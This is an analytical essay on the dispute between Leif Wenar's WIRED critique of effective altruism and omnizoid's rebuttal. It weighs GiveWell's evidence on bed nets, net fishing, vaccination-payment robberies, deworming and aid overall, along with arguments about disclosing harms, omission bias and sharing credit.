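# Omnizoid's Rebuttal of Leif Wenar's WIRED Critique of Effective Altruism

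## Wenar's essay and the post that answered it

In March 2024 the magazine WIRED published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", an attack on the effective altruism movement by the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar. On 4 April a blogger with the username omnizoid answered it with "On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism", posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites where people in and around the movement debate. Much of the dispute is about how often aid to poor countries hurts people and what someone with money to give should do about that.

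Effective altruism, or EA, is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. The name also covers the movement around that project, whose founding figures include the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its members back causes from malaria prevention to the safety of artificial intelligence. "Evidence" has a rather narrow sense here. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) complains that EAs appeal to randomised trials, or something like them, and to the metrics of welfare economics in order to pick out cheap programmes with the largest benefits. (A randomised trial assigns people or villages to a programme by chance and compares them with those left out.)

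When EAs give to the poor, they often follow GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends programmes by the good it thinks they do per dollar. Its best-known figure is the cost per life saved, a programme's cost divided by the number of deaths GiveWell estimates it prevents. *Poverty Is No Pond* (Wenar, 2011) describes how GiveWell began in 2006, when two hedge-fund managers in their mid-twenties wanted to give away some of their income, asked charities for evidence of results, and found that most had none. By 2009 GiveWell was recommending PSI, a charity that sold subsidised bed nets against malaria, mainly in Africa. It estimated PSI's cost per life saved at between $623 and $2,367, and settled on $820.

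Much of this giving rests on an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you plainly ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. Singer draws from this case the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Writing during the Bengal famine, he adds the factual premise that relief organisations can get our money to a refugee there almost as effectively as we could help someone on our own block. If both hold, people in rich countries must give away far more than they do. Wenar's essay calls this "the most famous argument in modern philosophy". *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) uses that phrase to explain why philosophers find EA so hard to abandon.

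### Wenar's case

Wenar has long worked on this subject. He holds a chair in the humanities at Stanford and directs its ethics centre. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's page *Leif Wenar* lists among his books *Blood Oil*, on tyrants and the trade in natural resources, and *Giving Well*, the collection on philanthropy that includes his 2011 chapter. In a 2003 article on what we owe to distant others, he was already asking the "empirical question" of how individuals can fulfil their duties to the distant poor.

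The chapter turns that into what Wenar calls the Donor's Question: how will each dollar I give, or each hour I spend campaigning for aid, affect the long-term well-being of people in other countries? He reports that aid experts have mostly not tried to answer it and that they disagree deeply about what aid does. He thinks this is chiefly because the places that receive aid are so complicated. Some money never reaches its intended recipients. One study found that Ugandan schools received only 13 percent of the grants meant for them because local officials took the rest. In the decade after Ethiopia's famine of the mid-1980s, food aid reached, on average, fewer than 23 percent of the households that were short of food. Better-off households resold much of what they got, which lowered prices and gave farmers less reason to grow more. Aid projects also hire skilled people away from other work.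 A World Bank project in Kenya paid its staff 12 to 24 times what a senior government economist earned. And where foreign charities run basic services, citizens have less reason to demand them from their own government.

No one reliably catches the failures, either. Agencies evaluate only a small share of their projects, and the people who ran a project usually do the evaluating. Wenar gives the example of a project in Kenya that replaced school textbooks with simpler flip-charts. A first analysis found that test scores rose by 20 percent of a standard deviation and a second found 5 percent, but a randomised trial found no improvement. He regards such trials as a clear advance, but worries that even good evaluators usually measure whether a project met its immediate aim, such as getting nets into houses, and almost never measure its effects on inflation, corruption or local politics. A charity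 that makes things worse also ordinarily faces no consequences, since the poor are neither its voters nor, in the usual sense, its customers.

Wenar uses PSI as his test case because it looked the least likely of GiveWell's recommended charities to have unintended effects. GiveWell calculated its figure for PSI from four numbers that PSI supplied: the nets distributed, the probability that people would use them, the probability that a net in use would save a life, and the budget. Wenar asks about counterfactual impact, which these numbers leave out. This is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the donation. In Madagascar, where PSI claimed its best results, UNICEF, the Red Cross and the health ministry were also distributing nets, so another agency might have supplied the same net without the donor's money. Other organisations gave nets away, and a trial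 in Kenya had found that charging for them greatly reduced the number of people who took one.

Wenar draws two conclusions that he calls modest. The first is that some aid probably leaves some people worse off, even where it helps on the whole. The second is that it is very hard for an ordinary donor to estimate the overall effect of a gift. He therefore thinks the pond is the wrong picture. In his replacement, you hand cash to a stranger, who may join other strangers in trying to rescue children from a lake, but who can apparently get there only by shoving through a crowded party on a pier with no railings. He expressly declines to say whether aid does more good than harm, and he recommends agnosticism. He does not recommend doing nothing, because he thinks that retreating into one's own affairs when the facts are uncertain dodges the problem, as does denying the facts.

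About five years later, a contributor to the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford took up the philosophical half of this in *Risky Giving*. The contributor points out that Singer's principle never ignored harm to others. Singer said in 1972 that "sacrificing" something significant includes causing something comparably bad, and Wenar admits this in a footnote. The contributor adds that we accept small risks to bystanders all the time. A parent who drives six hours to Disneyland for a nine-year-old's sake also puts at risk a baby who will get nothing from the trip, but few of us would say the parent has wronged the baby. The contributor suggests that a $50 gift to a deworming charity carries a similarly small risk of economic harm, though this is only a guess. The reply weakens Wenar's claim that Singer's principle cannot apply to our world, but leaves unanswered his complaint about the facts,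 which is the part he carried into WIRED.

Wenar's 2024 essay is much angrier; the quotations from it here come from replies to it. It attacks the movement itself, and its subtitle condemns the "ruinous philosophy" of the convicted crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. But Wenar's position on aid has barely changed. In the key passage, which Derek Bowman copied into a comment on John Q's *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* (2024), Wenar accepts "well-known risks of harm" as part of any responsible choice and adds that this "absolutely does not mean that 'aid doesn't work.'" He says giving can be admirable, and compares it to doctors prescribing drugs with known side effects. But he thinks nobody in aid should claim that "all they're doing is improving poor people's lives".

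Wenar thinks GiveWell comes close to claiming this. Its front page advertises the lives it thinks it has saved, and he says an honest page would also show the deaths GiveWell believes it has caused. He is thinking of cases like families fishing with bed nets and robbers killing people for a charity's vaccination payments.

He also thinks that EAs attach exact numbers to flimsy evidence. MacAskill had written that giving $3,000 to a lobbying group, the Clean Air Task Force, would cut carbon emissions by 3,000 metric tons a year. Wenar traced the figure to a report by one of Ord's research assistants, who had interviewed people at the group and some of its funders and filled the gaps with "best guesses" and "back of the envelope" calculations. MacAskill also cited the rise in African life expectancy from 36.7 years in 1950 to 56 as evidence that aid has achieved something. Wenar calls this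 "pure hooey" because not even aid's biggest boosters would credit it with a rise of 50 percent.

Wenar's last argument is about power: donors make the decisions, and people who had no say live with the results. He wants donors to shift power to the poor and to be accountable for what they do. For large decisions, he proposes a "dearest test", in which you tell someone you love that you would stand by your choice even if that person could be among those it hurts.

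### Omnizoid's reply

Omnizoid wrote the reply, not Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who posts on LessWrong. Omnizoid's EA Forum profile is now under the name Bentham's Bulldog. Forethought, a research organisation, identifies the author of the blog Bentham's Bulldog as Matthew Adelstein on its page *Matthew Adelstein*. Adelstein is a philosophy graduate of the University of Michigan and was a visiting scholar at Forethought in 2026.

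Omnizoid first argues that he could accept every claim Wenar makes and still believe in the movement and the charities under attack, which he finds the strangest thing about the essay. He would have learned only that some of them have various drawbacks. He then objects to the mind-reading, such as Wenar's suggestion that Ord wanted to be "the hero".

Omnizoid also argues that Wenar misread MacAskill, who said only that there had been aid and that things had got better, not that aid caused the whole rise in life expectancy. Wenar had also asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy, given that other people invented the bed net. Omnizoid answers with the example of a court that splits five to four. Each judge in the majority caused the verdict, because it would have gone the other way without that judge's vote. In the same sense, a donor and an inventor can both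 save the boy. Omnizoid argues that Bankman-Fried's fraud no more discredits EA than a gift from Al Capone would discredit the charity that received it. Omnizoid also points out that the research assistant whom Wenar dismissed as having no obvious experience in climate had written a report of nearly 500 pages on the existential risks of climate change and another of 174 pages on climate charities.

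Wenar ridicules MacAskill for writing that altruism "simply means improving the lives of others", because by that definition a wholly selfish person could be an altruist by accident. Omnizoid replies that the sentence begins "As I use the term" and belongs to an explanation of the movement's name. Omnizoid is right, since MacAskill goes on to say that many people think altruism implies sacrifice, and that he is happy to use the word without that implication.

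The longest part of the post is about method. Omnizoid argues that anyone can find downsides to anything, and that serious critics compare harms with benefits. He borrows a parody by the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends hitting oneself on the head with a baseball bat because it builds character and creates jobs for bat-makers. He says Wenar links to study after study (on health workers who leave government jobs for charities, or insurgents who attack aid projects) without asking how large the harms are compared with the lives saved. Omnizoid maintains that GiveWell relies on high-quality randomised trials, that these already reflect how people actually use what they receive, and that even well-known sceptics about aid speak well of health programmes. For aid in general, he cites a meta-analysis by Tarp and Mekasha that found a positive effect on economic growth.

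Omnizoid ends with the charge that matters most to him, that Wenar has written an excuse for inaction. He writes, "Acting may be risky but not acting is much riskier," and argues that if donors must look a loved one in the eye before they risk harming a stranger, they should have to do the same before they leave a child to die of malaria.

### The first readers

Philosophers and EAs had taken sides before omnizoid posted. On 28 March Brian Leiter, who runs a widely read blog about academic philosophy, called the essay "A pretty wicked takedown, but basically right" in *Philosopher Leif Wenar on effective (i.e., short-term, measurable) altruism*. A day earlier Arden (2024), a student and EA Forum member who had talked with Wenar, had shared the essay on the Forum and LessWrong and credited him with "a great job critiquing EA as a whole". Arden later took that back in an addition to the Forum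 version, linking to omnizoid's reply, describing the essay as "heavy on snark and light on substance", and concluding that there was probably not much reason to read it. Arden still thought Wenar had been kind and thoughtful in conversation. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought Wenar made an important and correct point about how thin some of GiveWell's evidence is, but was wrong or mean-spirited about almost everything else.

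Readers disagreed about what Wenar was claiming. On the academic blog Crooked Timber, John Q took the central premise to be that development aid is generally counterproductive. Bowman posted the passage about side effects to show that Wenar had denied this. The wording supports Bowman's reading, as does Wenar's refusal to make that judgment in 2011. Another commenter then argued that if Wenar means only that GiveWell overstates benefits and understates risks, EAs can agree and correct their estimates, but a sweeping attack on cost-effective giving requires harms that are not plainly much smaller than the benefits.

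## Do the side effects of aid outweigh the lives saved?

For the programmes GiveWell recommends, the side effects Wenar lists look small compared with the lives saved. The evidence is strongest for bed nets. But GiveWell now thinks a net campaign could do more harm than good in a few fishing communities, and omnizoid's post overstates how many lives nets save.

### What the net trials count

People sometimes fish with the mosquito nets they receive. In response, Omnizoid quotes at length two journalists, Kelsey Piper and Dylan Matthews, who explain why the trials already allow for this. In a randomised trial of nets, researchers count the deaths in every household that got one, including those that never hung it up. In one Kenyan trial, people used about 66 percent of the nets as intended, and the researchers kept the other third of households in the results. The Cochrane Collaboration, which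 reviews medical evidence, looked at five trials and found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17 percent, or 5.6 lives for every 1,000 children protected. Lowering that figure because some nets go unused would count the unused nets twice.

This argument only works if people use nets today about as much as they did in the trials. The two journalists Omnizoid cites disagree about that. Piper says people use 80 to 90 percent of nets as intended six months after receiving them, while Matthews says about 68 percent are hanging after six to eleven months. In *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), GiveWell estimates use at 63 percent, but admits that this is rough and that it hasn't checked the number against recent independent surveys. The argument still holds at that rate, which is close to the Kenyan figure of 66 percent.

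Researchers who compare villages with and without free bed nets can still miss some harms. If fishing with the nets empties a lake that both groups eat from, children in both groups go hungry and the researchers see no difference. They will also miss damage that appears after the trial ends or affects people outside the study area.

A trial can miss good effects in the same way. Slate Star Codex's *Slow But Steady* (2016) quotes the EA group Giving What We Can as saying that the insecticide kills mosquitoes that would otherwise have infected neighbours without nets. If some of those neighbours live in the comparison villages, the trial understates the benefits of nets. The design alone therefore doesn't show whether the missing effects make nets look better or worse than they are, which depends largely on how much fishing with the nets harms fish stocks.

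### Fishing with bed nets

Wenar wrote that GiveWell "has said nothing" while studies of the possible harms accumulated. GiveWell had already looked at the question, and in April 2024, a month after the essay, it commissioned a quick review from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The review, *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries*, took 16 hours of work and found no quantitative evidence that nets deplete fish stocks. This is only weak reassurance, because the review also found hardly any attempts to measure the effect.

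Surveys show that mosquito nets are heavily used for fishing in some communities. Among 2,454 fishers in six Mozambican villages, an average of 27 percent used them, ranging from 10 to 42 percent across villages. About two thirds of 280 people in lakeside villages in Benin did too. Rethink Priorities combined the highest of these figures with the number of people who fish in Africa and estimated that roughly 0.7 percent of the whole population fishes with mosquito nets, though it thought the figure could be as high as 5 percent.

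Mosquito nets have a very fine mesh, so people who fish with them catch young fish. Some fisheries scientists think this ruins a stock, while others reply that most young fish die anyway. The reviewers found one promising natural experiment at Lake Kariba, where Zimbabwe regulated fishing gear for decades and Zambia, on the other shore, did not. Researchers saw no sign of overfishing on the Zambian side, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone there had used a mesh as fine as a mosquito net's.

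GiveWell's *Analysis of Harms from Fishing with Insecticide-Treated Nets* (2025), which recent criticism partly prompted, puts numbers on all this. It works roughly as follows:

- A quarter of fishers use nets from a campaign. They catch less than other fishers and would have caught much of it with other gear anyway, so total fishing rises by about 4 percent.
- Many fisheries are already near their limit, so the extra fishing, the fine mesh and the insecticide together lower fish stocks by about 2 percent for five years.
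- Fish supplies only about 4 percent of the protein people eat, and they replace half of what they lose with other food, so few more children become malnourished.

In a campaign for a million people, this comes to one extra child death from malnutrition. GiveWell doubles that to account for harms such as lost income and adds a quarter for others such as pollution, for a total equivalent to about two child deaths. It weighs this against benefits equivalent to preventing 882 child deaths.

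Most of the inputs are guesses, as GiveWell repeatedly says, and it knows of no direct evidence that fish catches are worse in places with net campaigns. But the guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of about 400 for the harm to cancel the benefit. At the pessimistic end of GiveWell's middle range for both numbers, the harm is 16 and the benefit is 400, so the benefit is still 25 times the harm.

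Some places do worse than average. In one survey on Lake Tanganyika in Tanzania, more than 80 percent of households had fished with a treated net at some point. GiveWell calls a place a "hot spot" if nearly everyone does this and the fishery is already overfished. Nets there protect people for only about 60 percent as long as in an ordinary area, so the benefit per million people falls from 882 to 529, while the harm rises from 2 to 182. That leaves a benefit of 347, about 60 percent less than in an ordinary area. Roughly two thirds of the loss comes from lost malaria protection, and much of the rest comes from damage to the fish.

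GiveWell's best guess is that campaigns still do more good than harm in hot spots, but it finds the opposite plausible. It thinks hot spots make up fewer than 1 in 200 distributions, and it doesn't know how to find them in advance. It continues to fund campaigns, with over $125 million for two charities in 2025. Given the averages, I find it hard to see what else it should do. But Wenar's complaint about bed nets is strongest here, because a programme that helps nearly everybody else can leave a family beside a depleted lake worse off, and that harm won't be visible in a national average.

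### How many lives do nets save?

Omnizoid quotes Matthews's claim that the 282 million nets distributed in 2022 saved about 1.58 million lives. Matthews multiplied 282 million by the Cochrane rate of 5.6 per 1,000, which treats every net as one protected child, but most people who sleep under nets are not small children. For Uganda, GiveWell assumes that 1.8 people sleep under each net and that 17 percent of the population is under five. At those rates, 282 million nets cover about 86 million young children. If the Cochrane rate is deaths prevented per year, the nets save about 480,000 lives a year, or just under a million over the two years that GiveWell thinks a net works.

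Even that figure may be too high. GiveWell estimates that in Uganda malaria directly or indirectly kills 0.64 percent of children without nets each year, and that sleeping under a net cuts this by 51 percent, which saves 3.3 lives per 1,000 children a year. This rate applies only to children who sleep under the nets, so this calculation does have to allow for unused nets, which lowers the total to about 180,000 a year. Uganda isn't representative of every country, and neither estimate counts older children and adults. But the evidence supports a figure in the hundreds of thousands better than it supports 1.58 million, and omnizoid's argument would have worked just as well with the smaller number.

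He also relies too heavily on trials to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Trials show what nets do for the people who get them. A donor also needs to know whether those people would have got nets anyway, which was Wenar's question about Madagascar in 2011. GiveWell now includes this in its estimate. It thinks there is a 20 to 60 percent chance, depending on the place, that other funders would replace its money, and it lowers its estimate for Uganda by 32 percent as a result. It also subtracts 5 to 30 percent for insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, and assumes that for every death recorded as malaria, malaria indirectly causes another 0.75. These adjustments are judgments, some of them shaky. With all of them included, GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs $3,000 to $8,000, depending on the location.

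That estimate has been fairly stable. In July 2026, GiveWell still rated net campaigns at 9 to 23 times its benchmark of giving people cash (*Malaria Consortium — Additional M&E for ITN campaign in Ondo, Nigeria, 2025*, 2026). It was also considering outside monitors to reduce bias, which would partly address Wenar's complaint about charities that check their own work.

### The robbery in Nigeria

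New Incentives, another charity GiveWell recommends, offers small cash payments to get more children in northern Nigeria vaccinated. Wenar found reports in GiveWell's analysis that armed men had attacked places where the money was held. In one attack, a bandit killed two people and kidnapped two children. Wenar objects that GiveWell left the deaths out of its calculations. Omnizoid replies that "we only have reports of it happening once". That may be right about the killings, but it leaves out the other attacks Wenar mentions in the same passage.

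A commenter on the EA Forum started from a cost of $4,559 per life saved and calculated how that figure would change if, for the sake of argument, two people died for every $100,000 donated. At the original cost, $100,000 saves 21.9 lives. Subtracting the two deaths leaves 19.9, which raises the cost to about $5,016 per life. The commenter arrived at $4,776 instead, which is the result of subtracting only one death.

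The commenter knew that the $100,000 figure was unrealistic. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), GiveWell has directed over $120 million to the programme since 2020. At $4,559 per life, that saves about 26,300 people, and subtracting two deaths raises the cost per life saved by about 35 cents. If eighteen more deaths had gone unreported, the cost would rise by about $3.50 in total. It would take about 260 killings to raise it by one percent. This estimate is rough, since GiveWell may not have spent all the money yet and the cost per life changes from year to year. It also leaves out the kidnapped children and the fear that such attacks spread. But no plausible correction would make the robbery change the total much.

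The side effects of stopping the payments matter far more than the two killings. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* describes weaknesses that GiveWell found when it set out to criticise its own recommendations. One was that it had thought too little about what happens after the payments end. GiveWell now estimates that ending them makes the programme 10 to 30 percent less cost-effective in new states. Even the low end would add roughly $500 to the cost per life saved, well over a thousand times the effect of the killings. Wenar was right that GiveWell's models left out harms, but the vivid example he picked hardly affects the result.

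GiveWell also makes plain mistakes. In July 2025 it found an error in its calculation of how many lives New Incentives had saved, though it still expected the corrected figure to be well above its original forecast. At a June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, GiveWell's staff admitted that the organization had not always followed up on past grants as well as it should have. This admission supports Wenar's old point that people in aid seldom find out what their projects did.

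### Insurgents and health workers

Two of Wenar's other examples concern aid more broadly. One is his claim that aid "can increase deadly attacks by armed insurgents". Omnizoid calls the study behind this claim "hilariously unconvincing". According to omnizoid, insurgents in the Philippines attacked an aid programme a few times because they feared losing popular support if it succeeded.

This is a strange rebuttal. If insurgents kill people because a programme works well, those deaths still count against it, and whoever plans the next programme ought to expect such attacks. Omnizoid's mechanism does imply that the aid was doing some good, which could be weighed against the harm, but he doesn't weigh them. He gives no count of the attacks or the dead beyond "a few", although his main complaint about Wenar is that Wenar lists harms without their size. A better reply is that we can learn little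 about handing out bed nets elsewhere from a development programme in rebel territory.

Omnizoid also understates Wenar's point about health workers. Wenar says studies find that when charities hire health workers away from government jobs, this "can increase infant mortality". Omnizoid quotes the sentence, but then describes the research as merely noting that such workers could have provided other services "and that might be bad", which leaves out the infant deaths. He adds that the trials GiveWell uses already show that the benefits outweigh the harms, but a trial of bed nets cannot measure what happens when a charity recruits a village's only nurse.

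A better answer is that a charity that buys nets for a government has less need to poach government staff. GiveWell's money goes mostly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets, and GiveWell explains that governments then distribute them through their own national malaria programmes. The campaigns may still take up weeks that health workers would have spent on other work, so this reduces the worry without quite removing it.

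### Do scholars agree about this kind of aid?

Omnizoid claims that the aid EA organisations support "generates virtually no controversy among serious scholars", and cites two people. Holden Karnofsky says that the best-known critics of aid have no significant arguments against the work of GiveWell's top charities, but he co-founded GiveWell, so he is hardly an independent source. Angus Deaton, an economist known for his scepticism about aid, credits health campaigns, including those against smallpox and river blindness, with "saving millions of lives". His view is much stronger evidence, and net campaigns resemble the programmes he praises in that they target a single disease. But his praise for the eradication of smallpox doesn't establish whether every charity on GiveWell's list deserves its place.

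Deworming is a counterexample to omnizoid's claim about "well-targeted aid". For years it was among GiveWell's favourite causes, while researchers disagreed about how much good the pills do in a dispute known as the worm wars. GiveWell's case relied on one long-term study in Kenya, and partly for that reason it discounted the study's result by 87 percent. Green (2022) reported in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* that GiveWell then removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities because their effects were too uncertain. This happened a year and a half before omnizoid wrote his rebuttal. His claim would have been easier to defend if he had said "bed nets" instead of "well-targeted aid".

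Wenar attacked deworming too. One commenter on the LessWrong post where Arden shared the essay thought he had a point, and joked that GiveWell's evidence often came down to one phone call with a mid-ranking employee who had "good vibes". GiveWell replied on 3 April 2024 in a comment on its *March 2024 open thread* (2024). It said that most or all of the essay's information was available on GiveWell's website, but that some of what WIRED published was misleading or inaccurate. It explained that the conversation Wenar cited was only about whether the charity Deworm the World improved government programmes. The charity may do more good by getting governments to run such programmes at all. It pays the direct costs in the parts of Kenya, Pakistan and Nigeria where it works, and GiveWell thinks that without outside money deworming there would probably not happen or would happen much less consistently.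 GiveWell had also reviewed the charity's monitoring data and spoken to officials in Nigeria, Kenya and India.

That is a decent answer to the charge that GiveWell relied on one conversation. It explains why the charity may get pills to more children. It doesn't address how much the pills improve their lives, which was the question the researchers disagreed about and the reason GiveWell had cut the programmes from its list.

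### Aid as a whole

For aid in general, omnizoid relies on Tarp and Mekasha's meta-analysis, which found a positive average effect on economic growth. The effect held up when they added newer studies and tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. This is evidence against the view that aid does nothing, but Wenar says he doesn't hold that view. Aid can raise growth on average even if some projects leave people worse off. The average effect on growth is also little help to a donor considering bed nets, whose main benefit is preventing children's deaths.

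John Q, who reads Wenar as a sceptic about aid altogether, offers a simpler argument. If all the aid to Africa since the end of colonial rule, nearly a trillion dollars, had raised life expectancy by one year and achieved nothing else, it would still have added at least a billion years of life, at about $1,000 each. Rich countries pay $50,000 or more for an extra year of life through medical care, and at that price a billion years would cost at least $50 trillion. John Q assumes the one-year gain and doesn't try to prove it. But his argument shows what is wrong with Wenar's "pure hooey" remark, because aid could be responsible for only a small fraction of the rise in African life expectancy and still be very good value.

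In the comments, Chris Armstrong agreed that Wenar is too gloomy about the research. He argued that pessimistic claims about aid go unchallenged because many political theorists don't feel confident with empirical work on it. John Q made the opposite error when he dismissed net fishing as far-fetched, but he corrected his post after a commenter sent him evidence that people do it.

The aid cuts of 2025 left gaps that other funders did not reliably fill. This bears on one part of the dispute, because a gift would make little difference if other funders always stepped in when a donor held back. On its podcast, GiveWell described an emergency grant for three million rapid diagnostic tests for Nigeria. It was also looking into paying to deliver mosquito nets that had already been bought, a cost that large donors such as the Global Fund used to cover. In another episode, its chief executive, Elie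 Hassenfeld, discussed GiveWell's support for seasonal malaria chemoprevention as a response to the cuts at USAID, the American aid agency. Chemoprevention gives children preventive medicine in the months when malaria spreads most.

People can directly observe that a test is missing or a net wasn't delivered. To estimate how many people died as a result, researchers have to model who would have used the test or net and how likely those people were to fall ill, using much the same assumptions as GiveWell's estimates of lives saved. A forecast of deaths from the aid cuts therefore isn't independent proof that aid was saving that many lives. Independent proof would require comparing recorded deaths in places that lost programmes with deaths in similar places that kept them.

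## What donors and charities owe the people they affect

Even if a charity saves far more people than it harms, as bed net campaigns seem to, Wenar still objects to how EAs talk about what they do to poor people and to how little say poor people have in it. Omnizoid answers some of these objections well but barely addresses the rest.

### Should a charity advertise its harms?

Wenar wants GiveWell's front page to show the deaths it thinks it has caused. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends EA and whom omnizoid quotes at length, thinks such a page would mislead people. He calls this "moral misdirection", which means drawing people's attention away from a more important moral truth, even if every sentence is accurate. For example, someone who shares news of every violent crime by an immigrant, and of no crime by anyone else, may never tell a lie but will still leave his readers with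 a false belief about immigrants.

Chappell also imagines a counterpart to Wenar who writes about deaths from vaccines. This writer grants that vaccines work, but insists that nobody in public health should claim that all they do is improve health, and wants rare complications displayed prominently. Some readers would skip their vaccinations, and some of them would die.

The analogy works well against Wenar's idea of reporting deaths on a charity's front page. If a vaccination charity announced two deaths there, most visitors would assume the vaccine was bad, and few would guess that a bandit had come looking for the cash. But vaccines come with a leaflet listing their side effects, and the person who takes the risk usually also gets the protection. A family whose lake has fewer fish because the neighbours fished with their bed nets got no such warning. Chappell judges honesty by whether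 people end up with more accurate beliefs about what matters most. For a donor, that may be whether the gift helps, but a health ministry planning a campaign beside a lake needs to know how the nets could affect the fish.

Several EAs took a middle position. One commenter thought GiveWell should say which bad effects of its programmes are most likely and how severe they are. Another had always assumed that "lives saved" was a net figure, and was surprised to learn that GiveWell didn't subtract deaths. A third preferred separate tallies of benefits and harms so that donors could weigh them themselves, since suffering might count for more than well-being. Chappell doesn't object to GiveWell listing small harms that it leaves out of its model. So the two sides are closer on disclosure than they sound, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what goes on the front page.

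*Effective Altruism's Blind Spot*, a later post on the EA Forum, goes further. It proposes that evaluators track what happens to people a programme doesn't serve, take qualitative evidence and the views of those affected more seriously, and mark a programme down when a harm is plausible but hard to measure. The last proposal is risky because good effects, such as the protection a bed net gives to neighbours, can also be hard to measure. An evaluator who adjusts only for hard-to-measure harms will underestimate the programme's value.

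### Rough numbers and the dollar-a-ton claim

Wenar objects that GiveWell advertises precise results while, in the fine print, it calls the inputs very rough guesses and warns readers not to take the results literally. Chappell replies that someone can give a number as a best estimate without claiming to be certain of it. He thinks critics wrongly suppose that we must either obey calculations blindly or ignore them. Training a guide dog costs about $50,000, while $50 can restore the sight of someone with trachoma, an eye infection. Both figures could be badly wrong and giving to trachoma treatment would still do more for the blind.

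People tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a number. One commenter pointed to an EA reference page that gave $5,500 as the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, with no range. Chappell thought that was fine for casual readers. Another commenter compared it to a mechanic's estimate of $1,000, where you should be ready to pay $1,200 but can fairly be annoyed by a bill for $2,000. A single figure seems honest enough if the true uncertainty is roughly what a sensible reader would assume.

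MacAskill's claim about the Clean Air Task Force, which works out at a dollar per ton of carbon, fails that standard. Omnizoid defends the researcher behind the figure by citing the length of his reports, but the 174-page one is the report Wenar is attacking, so it is hardly evidence of its own quality. A commenter on Schliesser's post defended it better, arguing that the report tried to assess whether climate lobbying works, which is very hard to measure, and was open about its limits. The commenter added that critics had spent years complaining that EAs ignored political change.

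That defends the report, but MacAskill's readers got the number without the caution. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, published the report in 2018. One of its climate analysts later agreed on the EA Forum that MacAskill should not have used it as his primary evidence, and recalled advising against it. The analyst added that Founders Pledge had not relied on the estimate since at least 2020, two years before MacAskill's book came out. In *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism*, omnizoid says that all of Wenar's objections to such quotations are wrong, but Wenar was right about this one.

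The mistake matters less for MacAskill's conclusion that giving to the group does more for the climate than recycling. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too optimistic, $3,000 would prevent 30 tons, far more than a household prevents by recycling for a year. (If the lobbying achieved nothing, the donation prevents nothing.) But a hundredfold error could easily lead someone choosing between two climate charities to pick the wrong one.

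### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Wenar's dearest test is for people making "some big call". They must consider whether they could tell someone they love that they would go ahead even if that person might be among those hurt. Omnizoid accepts the test only if people who decide not to act must also take it. Chappell accuses Wenar of omission bias, which means treating harm from acting as worse than an equal or greater harm from not acting.

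Omnizoid's correction is fair. In Wenar's test, the person you love can be harmed but never saved, so any programme that harms someone looks terrible. A more even-handed version would place that person at random among everyone the decision affects. If a bed-net campaign saves far more people than it harms, that person would be far more likely to be saved than harmed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in EA, also thinks the test should treat acting and not acting the same way. But he likes it as an exercise, because EAs facing important decisions can get caught up in abstractions and lose track of things they already know.

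Still, calling this a "bias" assumes the point at issue. Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to save someone, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give five others his organs. If charities harmed people in that way, it wouldn't be enough to show that they save more people than they kill.

However, it is hard to find a plausible rule against causing harm that condemns donors and charities. A rule that covered every harm an act leads to, however indirectly, would forbid almost everything, including the publication of Wenar's essay. A commenter on his later *Open Letter to Young EAs* observed that a widely read article will slightly change when some of its readers conceive children, and so who lives and dies for centuries. A rule that covered only direct harms would miss most of Wenar's examples, because a family chose to fish with the net and a bandit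 chose to rob the charity.

A middle position is that there is a duty to take care. We often blame people for harm done by others that they could have foreseen and easily prevented. A charity can take care without closing. One that moves cash through dangerous areas ought to think hard about how it stores the money, and one that gives out nets should try to learn where people fish with them. Omnizoid likens calling for an investigation after one robbery to demanding a study of whether banks do more harm than good because someone robbed one, but banks do review their security after a robbery.

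Omnizoid and Chappell also hold Wenar responsible for what his readers do. Omnizoid thinks he should have applied the dearest test before publishing, and Chappell told him that more children would probably die of malaria if the essay persuaded people. A commenter replied that Wenar never tells anyone to stop giving and that the effect on donations is unclear. Neither Chappell nor the commenter offered any measurement, so Chappell's forecast is a rough estimate of the kind that bothers Wenar. Blaming Wenar for readers who keep their money also means blaming a charity for recipients who fish with their bed nets. Chappell can accept both, because he wants to weigh all indirect effects together. Anyone who excuses the charity because the bandit acted freely must also excuse Wenar.

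### Who saved the child?

Omnizoid's example of a five-to-four court decision shows that several people can each be necessary to one result, but it does not give a general rule for sharing credit.

Suppose judges vote six to three. If any one judge in the majority had switched sides, the same side would still have won, five to four. No single vote made the difference, yet the six judges together caused the verdict. Now suppose two donors each give half the cost of a programme that will save one child and can't run on half its budget. Each donor can truthfully claim to have saved a life, so adding up their claims gives two lives saved when only one child was.

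In the first half of the open letter, according to commenters, Wenar argues that GiveWell's figures leave out everyone except the donor, such as the factory workers who make the net and the mother who hangs it up. If we divide the credit among all of them, the donor's share is small, and if it all goes to the last person to act, the donor gets none. Wenar concludes that the donor's effect may be "small or even zero".

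Several readers thought he had confused credit with counterfactual impact. They pointed him to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which attacks what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view. In one of Parfit's cases, you and three others can save a hundred people, but only if all four of you help. You could instead save fifty other people by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue is 25, so the share-of-the-total view implies that you should leave. But you should obviously stay, because if you leave, fifty people live and a hundred die.

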